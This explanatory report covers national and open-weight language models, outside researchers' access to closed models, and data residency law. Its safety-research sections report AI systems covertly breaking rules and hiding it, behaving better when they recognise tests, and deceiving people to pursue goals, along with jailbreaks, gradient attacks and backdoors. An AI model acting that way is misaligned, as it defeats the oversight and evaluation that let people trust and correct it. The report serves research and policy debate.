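The larger model gained far more, although it was trained on only 33.5 billion tokens of new text, compared with 150 billion for the smaller one. Continued pretraining can't explain all of the gains. AI Singapore then trained both models on questions and answers and taught them to imitate a much larger NVIDIA model. Filipino scores rose even though the continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text. Some skills got worse, including the larger model's ability to recognise unsafe requests in Indonesian and Filipino.

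Burmese remains weak, and the tokenizer may be part of the reason. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and NVIDIA's handles several Asian scripts badly. In Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so the same document takes up about five times as much of the model's context window. AI Singapore could have replaced the tokenizer, but it would also have had to change the parts of the model that read and produce tokens.

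The computing for these runs was cheap. AI Singapore used 32 H200 chips for less than five days on the smaller model and less than eight days on the larger one, or about 3,700 and 6,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $11,000 and $18,000. By comparison, Switzerland's Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, took about 6 million chip-hours.

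Most of the expense lies elsewhere. SEA-LION shares a S$70 million national programme with a second model (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). The team had to hire scarce specialists, run experiments and pay copyright holders. It also used interviews to gather knowledge that was not online, such as the experiences of migrant workers.

### The gap to hosted models

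AI Singapore compares version 4.8 only with the NVIDIA models it came from. The best comparison with hosted models is *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which tested the Gemma-based version 4 and other models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table shows average scores for the eight languages with the least digital text, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Lower scores are better for translation, and higher scores for everything else.

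| Model | Maths | Science | Finding answers in a text | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (hosted) | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (hosted) | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 3.5 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 6.1 |

SEA-LION got about 16% of maths problems wrong, compared with less than 4% for Gemini. None of the three hosted models was its developer's strongest. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than SEA-LION at finding answers, mainly because it paraphrased when the test required exact quotations.

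The comparison with Gemma is more worrying for AI Singapore, because SEA-LION scored almost the same as the Gemma model it started from, despite about 500 billion tokens of extra training. The test may understate what SEA-LION learned, since its continued pretraining did not include four of the eight languages tested, among them Javanese and Cebuano. Han and colleagues also work at or with Google, which makes both Gemini and Gemma, and they translated existing questions, most of them from English. Still, the result suggests that switching to a newer and better base model may improve performance in a language more than further training an old one.

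SEA-LION's score in the eight languages also rose when it was told to summarise an English article in English and then translate the summary. The gain was 4.4 points, and hosted models can follow the same instruction.

SEA-LION looks better on local culture. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, the Qwen-based version 4 scored 81.85 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 78.68. AI Singapore staff helped write the test, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

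Hosted models have language problems that customers can't fix. Han and colleagues found that GPT-5's tokenizer needs almost seven times as many tokens for Lao as for the same text in English, while Gemini 3 Pro's needs 2.3 times as many. Vendors usually charge by the token, so a Lao ministry using GPT-5 could pay nearly seven times as much as an English-speaking one for the same text. The ministry could switch vendors but couldn't improve GPT-5's tokenizer.

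### When should a government build?

If a hosted model already handles Lao better than SEA-LION does, a government needs another reason to train its own. Lu and colleagues offer a framework for the decision. It arranges the options by how much control they give:

- **Buy:** the government pays for an API or a dedicated copy of a model.
- **Combine:** it licenses a closed base model and trains it further, connects a purchased model to its own documents, or forms a partnership that keeps the service inside the country.
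- **Build:** it adapts an open-weight model, as Singapore does, or trains one from scratch, as Switzerland did.

More control generally costs more and requires more expertise. The framework compares the options on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available staff and infrastructure, national fit, and how quickly prices and capabilities are changing. It doesn't weight these factors or produce a score, so two governments could use it and reach opposite conclusions.

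On language, it suggests that countries buy models where global companies already serve their main language well, and consider building their own for minority languages and dialects that those companies serve badly. The *DeepSEA* results weaken the case for building, at least for the languages tested. There is still a case for control whatever the test scores, because a government with its own model can decide how the model discusses national history and can keep it running in a crisis if a foreign supplier fails.

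The framework also describes a risk of waiting, which it calls "capability debt". Training costs may fall, but a state that never trains a model won't have people who know how. The framework suggests small early investments, such as pilot projects and tests in national languages, which would also help a government judge the hosted models it buys.

The paper warns that full pretraining is extremely costly and recommends adapting open models when money or expertise is short, even though several of its authors worked on SEA-LION or Apertus and might be expected to favour building. They also expect governments to use several kinds of model side by side. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its agencies to use the national model for everything.

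### Nova Forge: deep training on Amazon's machines

Amazon Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, offers continued pretraining on Nova, Amazon's family of closed models. It cost $100,000 a year at launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A health ministry with billions of words of medical records and research could start from a checkpoint that Amazon saved early, midway or late in Nova's development, according to the service's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*. AWS recommends the early checkpoint for customers with large amounts of raw text, because the model is then most ready to learn a new field. A later checkpoint has more finished skills that training could damage, so AWS trains it with smaller changes to the weights. AI Singapore similarly left out the usual final slowdown in training for version 4.8 of SEA-LION, so that the model would stay easier to change in the next stage.

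The ministry can then blend its text with data Amazon selected for training Nova. This may be the service's most valuable feature, because Amazon knows what Nova was trained on and can supply suitable data to replay, whereas a team that downloads Llama has to guess.

After that, the ministry can train the model on questions and answers, again mixed with Amazon's data, and finish with reinforcement learning. It can keep the scoring system on its own computers and send the scores to AWS through an API. This allows much more elaborate scoring than a short grading program could provide. For example, a drug company could use a chemistry simulator, and a robot maker could use its own testing software.

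AWS publishes statements from customers, which are advertisements rather than independent tests:

- Reddit says it is replacing several content-moderation models with a single, more accurate one, but gives no figures.
- GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, says its version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 at writing new code.
- Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, says its version of Nova 2 Lite beat models such as Claude Sonnet 4 by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules.

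These statements contain little information about continued pretraining. Nimbus credits supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, GlobalFoundries mentions two stages without naming them, and Reddit doesn't describe its method. The Claude models in the comparisons date from 2025, and Anthropic has released much stronger ones since. Still, the results suggest that a small Nova model can become very good at a narrow job, much like the tuned Microsoft models.

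### Who keeps the trained model?

AWS promises customers that "every model you build stays yours" and that their custom models stay in their own AWS accounts, but neither promise means that customers hold the weights. The user guide covers starting, training and deploying a model, but not downloading one. Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, also found no export mechanism in AWS's documentation. WorkOS, a software company, says in a blog post that AWS does not provide the raw weights.

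A customer can run the finished model through AWS's Bedrock and SageMaker. AWS's *Nova Forge Region Availability* lists only two regions, both in the United States. The health ministry could control who uses its model, but it apparently couldn't move the model to a national data centre or another cloud company. If AWS stopped supporting that version of Nova, the ministry, like OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, would have to train again on another model.

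A developer can train a model on a rented cloud and still keep the weights if it starts from a model it is free to download. AI Singapore did this with SEA-LION, training version 3 on AWS's computers and the Gemma-based version 4 on Google's, and published the weights of both. AWS now offers training for open-weight models such as Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen alongside Nova, so its customers don't have to build on a closed model.

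Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, makes this separation its main selling point. The customer writes the training program and chooses the data and the loss, while Thinking Machines runs the calculations on its own chips, which spares the customer from managing a large cluster. Tinker trains LoRA add-ons for open-weight models, so the customer can download both the add-on and the original model and use them elsewhere.

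LoRA may be a poor fit for teaching a whole language, because the small set of weights it adds has limited room for new knowledge. When Marek and colleagues trained a general model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. A team with hundreds of billions of tokens would probably do better to rent chips and train all the weights, as AI Singapore does.

Nova Forge shows that a vendor can offer continued pretraining without releasing its model's weights. But the public offers don't include the strongest closed models. Nova Forge covers only Amazon's own models, and for Amazon Ergo, its model for software engineering and AI agents, AWS lists fine-tuning but not continued pretraining. A ministry that wants to teach Lao medicine to one of the leading Claude or GPT models would have to negotiate a private deal, as the Mayo Clinic did with Microsoft, including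 who would own the resulting model.

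## Interpretability and safety research by outsiders

Researchers need weights for much more than continued pretraining. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) surveyed the other uses in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. From about 550 papers that mention a well-known open-weight model in the title or abstract, they identified 258 whose experiments required the weights. They also collected 137 papers that used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and sorted both sets into eight kinds of use.

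| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train a model for a particular task | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examination | Study a model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compression | Make a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No |
| Modification | Change a model in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | 16% | No |
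| Continued pretraining | Teach a model a language or field | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how a model runs on particular chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the answers | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers combine several uses. Nova Forge has since made continued pretraining possible on Amazon's closed models.

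Researchers did far less with the closed models. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting, and none fine-tuned the model. The other eight papers, which Miller and colleagues had to search for specifically, fine-tuned older models through OpenAI's API. That API accepted training files of up to 512 MB and reported two loss figures and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. Researchers could tell from these figures that the model was learning, but not what had changed inside it.

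Researchers in Singapore used the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral models to find several layers that seemed critical to safety, then edited them. The edited models were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and still answered harmless questions well. A customer of a hosted model could have measured how often jailbreaks worked, but couldn't have found or edited the layers.

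Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the study doesn't show what share of all AI research needs weights. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, and most of the models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Of the 258 papers, 49 use GPT-2, an even smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### Logits, activations and gradients

A researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does works mainly with its logits, activations and gradients.

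**Logits** are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it picks one. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would sabotage a task, and the model assigns a score (logit) of 2 to "yes" and 5 to "no", while every other answer has negligible probability. From a single run, the researcher can calculate that the probability of "yes" is about 4.7%. Without access to logits or probabilities, the researcher has to ask the question many times and count the answers. If the probability of "yes" is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 1,000 runs.

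Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect access to a model's probabilities to make estimates more accurate. They also warn that someone can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as the width of its layers. This gives vendors a reason to restrict access. The probabilities are less useful for long answers, because a model can express the same intention in thousands of ways.

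**Activations** are useful because a model often represents an idea as a direction in these numbers. A researcher can look for the direction with a probe, a small program that classifies activations. To build a simple one, the researcher records the model's activations h on two sets of prompts, for example safety tests and ordinary requests, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h on tests) − mean(h on ordinary requests)

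Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the method. If the averages are (3, 1) for tests and (1, 1) for ordinary requests, their difference, v, is (2, 0). The researcher scores a new prompt by multiplying each of its activations by the matching entry of v and adding the results. The midpoint of the two averages scores 4. A prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is above the midpoint's score, so the researcher infers that the model represents it as a test.

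The probe may have picked up something else, though. If all the tests were in formal English and the ordinary requests weren't, it might only detect formal English. Steering is a way to check. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h − αv

With α = 0.5, the activations (2.5, 4) become (1.5, 4), which score 3, on the "ordinary request" side. The model then continues from the altered activations. If its behaviour changes, and an equally large push in a random direction has no such effect, the direction probably helps cause the behaviour. A host could let researchers read activations but not change them, which would allow probes but not steering.

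Gradients measure how much an output would change if one of the numbers that produced it changed slightly. Researchers use them for attribution, estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. A common estimate multiplies each number by its gradient. If a score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed 1. Real models are more complicated, so the estimates are rough, and a careful researcher checks them by deleting the supposedly important words and running the model again.

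Gradients are just as useful for attacks, since they show which small change to an input will push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer. Miller and colleagues describe one project in which researchers altered images to control a model's output and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Safety researchers need such experiments to find weaknesses, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them too.

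### When a model notices the test

Safety tests are less informative if the model can recognise them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, an AI agent given a task in which it could secretly switch off a monitoring program may leave the program alone if it recognises the task as a test, then behave differently in real use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has studied the problem with OpenAI. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from this reasoning, covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or hides what it has done, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks instead, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

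The two results support each other, because removing the remarks made the model behave worse and adding them made it behave better. The starting rates differ, probably because the researchers removed remarks from runs that had them and added remarks to runs that didn't. Editing could have had side effects, since the model had to continue from reasoning it hadn't entirely written itself.

For this experiment, the researchers needed to see o3's full reasoning, rewrite it and let the model continue from there, but they did not need weights or activations. According to Apollo Research, standard access doesn't allow these steps, but a vendor could let researchers take them without revealing anything about the model's internals.

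Reading a model's reasoning reveals its awareness of being tested only when the model writes that awareness down. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into text. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. With a newer translation tool, Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

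These figures are harder to interpret than the o3 results. Nobody knows the true rate of unspoken awareness, so the tools' estimates can't be checked against it, and a different tool or set of tests can produce a very different number. But in steering experiments on Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to evaluation awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. That suggests the tools had found something that affects behaviour.

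Outside researchers would need to read the model's activations to repeat the Mythos Preview measurement, and change them to repeat the steering. Anthropic's staff could do both because Anthropic holds the weights.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume a model always knows it is being tested unless they have the access to show otherwise. That assumption is much stronger than awareness rates of 6.5% or even 16% would support, and Apollo Research would benefit from wider access because its business is this kind of testing. Still, caution seems reasonable, because the o3 results show that a modest amount of awareness can hide a lot of bad behaviour.

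It also proposes that outside evaluators get any kind of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. For instance, if Anthropic steers a model to make it less aware of tests, it should give outsiders a version with the same steering. The weights would stay on Anthropic's machines, and the outsiders would still have to trust that Anthropic had found the right direction to suppress.

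### Three levels of access and the EU Code

People who negotiate over access often mean different things by "access". Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers, full reasoning, earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with any loss, the filters themselves |
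| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, outline of in-house results, details of safeguards | In-house test methods, settings used in the released product | Make-up of the training data, full in-house reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

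Even AL1 gives far more access than an ordinary customer gets. A university with an API account can't switch off the vendor's filters or test a version of the model without safety training, so it may not be able to tell whether the model can't do a dangerous task or is just refusing to.

The Mythos Preview experiments would require AL3. The o3 experiment is harder to assign to a level, because evaluators at AL1 can read the model's reasoning but no level explicitly allows them to rewrite it.

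Charnock and colleagues designed the levels partly to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign are expected to give outside evaluators of their riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code doesn't define exactly what access is appropriate, but it treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations.

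Charnock and colleagues match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On this reading, a company that signs has to provide at least AL1, which includes the model's full reasoning and versions with few safeguards. They admit that others may read the Code differently. Apollo Research notes that the Code already mentions activations, gradients and logits as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators, and wants EU guidelines to extend this access to outsiders.

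Companies have often given outsiders much less time than the Code suggests. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is enough time to run existing tests, but probably not to design new ones or work out why a surprising result occurred.

More access also creates risks for the company. An evaluator could leak trade secrets, or use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator with enough access to activations and gradients might also reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's permissions and recording each evaluator's activity. They consider AL2 feasible for leading companies now. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators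 had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting a few outside evaluators work inside their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

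EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from their reports but, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, can't veto their conclusions. The terms appear to have been contentious across the industry. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

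METR's first report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the power to remove evidence matters. METR's staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether it chose the right one.

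OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
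| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts |

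Goodfire appears to have the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the project will last six weeks from early December and that OpenAI isn't paying for it. OpenAI has to approve each team member. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

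Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see it, but the public might not learn about a serious problem in an unreleased model.

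Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the deal.

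On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes the project and the choice of evaluators, but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

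The projects also fall short of what some researchers recommend. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. An evaluator who stays for six weeks may miss problems that appear in the next model.

These evaluators can learn things that they could not learn from the weights alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. These risks depend partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. A university that obtained the weights of GPT-6 Astra could study the model's activations in detail but would not learn about these procedures from them.

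### What a university or a foreign institute gets

Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can open an API account and send prompts. This is enough for many useful studies. For example, one team that Miller and colleagues describe compared the coding skills of 26 open and closed models through prompting alone. Outside researchers have fewer options for fine-tuning now that OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers, and they have no standard way to read a leading closed model's activations.

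A foreign government's institute may get more access if the vendor agrees. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, have given the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. But the UK institute has a large technical staff and close relations with the companies, and an institute in a smaller country may have little to offer in return. The companies also decide which models to share and for how long.

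Lack of access to the weights is a serious problem for a government that suspects a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. If a defence ministry worried that a hosted model would write insecure code whenever a prompt mentioned a certain project, it could test thousands of phrases without finding the trigger. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, would give it a better chance, though no guarantee. The vendor could run those methods for the ministry, but a ministry that suspects the vendor would have little reason to trust the results.

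Outside researchers can test open-weight models without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes METR's past tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but says its tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had "no company involvement". The university in Lisbon, like METR, could run such tests without a relationship with either company.

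A vendor could narrow this gap by letting approved researchers run white-box experiments through an API. The amount of data would be one obstacle. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer for each token, one token produces about 1.3 MB of activations at two bytes per number, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1.3 GB. Sending a probe to the vendor would be easier, because a probe for one layer takes up only 16 KB. The vendor would then know exactly what the researcher was looking for, which matters if the research might embarrass the vendor.

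Engineers are working on ways to protect both sides, including secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that neither side can fully inspect. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become faster and easier to use before companies can rely on them widely.

### Repeating an experiment

Other scientists can check a result properly only if they can repeat the experiment. Suppose a university tests a hosted model 500 times and sees covert actions in 13% of runs. A year later, another university runs the same test 500 times and gets 20%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four percentage points, so something has probably changed. But the second university can't tell whether the vendor updated the weights, adjusted a filter, rewrote the hidden instructions that come before each prompt, or changed how the model picks tokens.

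Researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematical ability had to use the website because OpenAI had not yet opened its API for GPT-4. Miller and colleagues report that the researchers had no official information about which version they were using. They also couldn't see or change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

An API that offers fixed, dated versions solves part of the problem, but only until the vendor retires them. OpenAI's usual three to six months' notice may run out before a journal has finished reviewing a paper. Once the model is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Vendors could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping old models available to researchers, who would need much less computing power than ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of stable access, partly because it makes it harder for companies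 to report only their best results.

Someone who holds the weights can keep the same file indefinitely and share a copy or a download link with others. Anyone can still run the GPT-2 weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The same weights can still produce slightly different results, because different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change a close choice between two tokens and then the rest of the answer. A team trying to replicate a result should therefore compare rates over many runs instead of expecting identical text.

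Work by evaluators inside the companies is even harder to repeat. Another university can't rerun METR's investigation at Anthropic, and the published report leaves out most of the best evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A company could partly address the problem by inviting a second organisation to check the first one's work with the same access.

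### How far open-weight models can stand in for closed ones

Researchers can do much of this work on open-weight models, which have a good record. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model without retraining all of it, in a paper that has more than 4,000 citations. In 2022, another team used GPT-2 to test a faster way for models to handle long texts, and at least seven other papers in the CSET sample used that method. A technique that works on an open model can spread to closed models because their developers read the same papers.

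Some findings about behaviour also seem to apply to both open-weight and closed models. Apollo Research found that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, could deceive people in pursuit of a goal, as could closed models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A university could now try the o3 experiment on an open-weight reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, without asking anyone for access to its reasoning. If removing remarks about tests led to more covert actions in that model too, that would be good evidence that the effect is general.

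The university couldn't infer from the result how often GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 behaves this way. Evaluation awareness seems to grow with a model's general ability to reason about its situation, so a small model that rarely notices tests could make the problem look minor. Two models of the same size may also behave very differently if one developer rewarded honesty during training and the other mostly rewarded finished tasks.

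Findings about internals are even more specific to each model. A probe for evaluation awareness in Llama would be useless on Claude, because training gives each model its own arrangement of activations. Researchers can reuse the method, but somebody with access to Claude's activations has to build and check a new probe. The layers that the Singapore team edited in Llama 2 and Mistral also give little indication of where the effects of safety training are located in Anthropic's models, or whether they are concentrated in a few layers.

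The size gap has narrowed since the CSET study. Researchers can now download models such as Inkling, which is more than ten times the size of most models in the study. Many university teams will still choose small models because they can't afford large ones. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single chip, while Inkling needs several. Calculating gradients requires even more memory. A team with a modest budget can test an idea on several small models of increasing size and see whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears. The result is only weak evidence about the largest models, since some abilities may appear only beyond the sizes the team can afford.

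Missing training data is another obstacle. None of the models in the CSET study had public pretraining data, so researchers could find a harmful tendency in a model's activations but not trace it to the texts that caused it. A few models, such as OLMo and BLOOM, do have public training data. Evaluators inside a company may have an advantage, because OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo Research relevant training data for its closed models.

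## Data residency: the order to keep ChatGPT records and Microsoft's testimony in France

A government that sends documents to a vendor's machines may worry about who can read them. Suppose a French health agency uses a hosted model to summarise patients' complaints. A vendor that offers "data residency" usually promises to store the complaints in a particular region. The agency also needs to know where the model processes them, how long the host keeps a copy, and which countries' courts can make the host hand that copy over.

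A host with a good answer to one of these questions may have bad answers to the others. A host could store the complaints in Frankfurt, process them in Ohio when its European machines are busy, promise to delete them after 30 days, and still have to obey a judge in New York. In 2025, a court order in an American lawsuit overrode a promise to delete ChatGPT records, and Microsoft testified in Paris about whether storing data in Europe keeps it from American authorities.

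### The order to keep ChatGPT records

OpenAI normally erases API logs and deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*, the Times wanted the conversations as possible evidence that ChatGPT was using its articles unlawfully. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI asked a district judge to overturn the order. Its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calls the order unprecedented and argues that no evidence justified one so broad.

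According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as the API for customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise, and the court confirmed at a hearing on May 27 that Enterprise was excluded. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. This was stronger protection than an exclusion from the order, because it did not depend on how a judge read the order.

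OpenAI's list had no exemptions by country, so the order appears to have covered European conversations too. When OpenAI addressed whether keeping them broke the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

If the French agency had used the API on ordinary terms and sent 1,000 complaints a day, OpenAI would normally have held about 30,000 of them at any time. By the end of the 136-day order, it would have held about 166,000, including those already in its logs when the order began. The agency would have had no connection to The New York Times or its lawsuit. OpenAI put the extra data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

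OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. Wang let the company resume its usual deletions but told it to keep the logs it had already saved. In October, OpenAI said it still held limited user data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. The company no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It said it would not give the remaining data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time".

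The court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a separate random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI said in November 2025 that it would comply while it appealed. The sample excluded API customers and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. It also ended months before the period covered by the preservation order, so it probably contained mostly conversations that users had never deleted.

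Regional storage alone would not have protected the agency, since the order applied to OpenAI's logs and OpenAI is an American company.

### Microsoft's testimony and the CLOUD Act

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee investigating public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives under oath. The hearing notice, Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), names them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys goods and services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. They asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. "No, I cannot guarantee" it, he replied, in the English translation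 by All About Industries.

The answer follows from American law. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, explains that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities make a provider preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody or control", even if the data is outside the United States. To obtain the contents of a message or file, investigators need a warrant from an American judge, who must find reasonable grounds to believe that the material contains evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction.

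The agency's complaints could therefore be stored in a Microsoft data center near Paris and still fall under the Act, because Microsoft controls the computers there. The provider can challenge the warrant, for example by arguing that it conflicts with French law. If the challenge fails, the provider has to comply or break American law.

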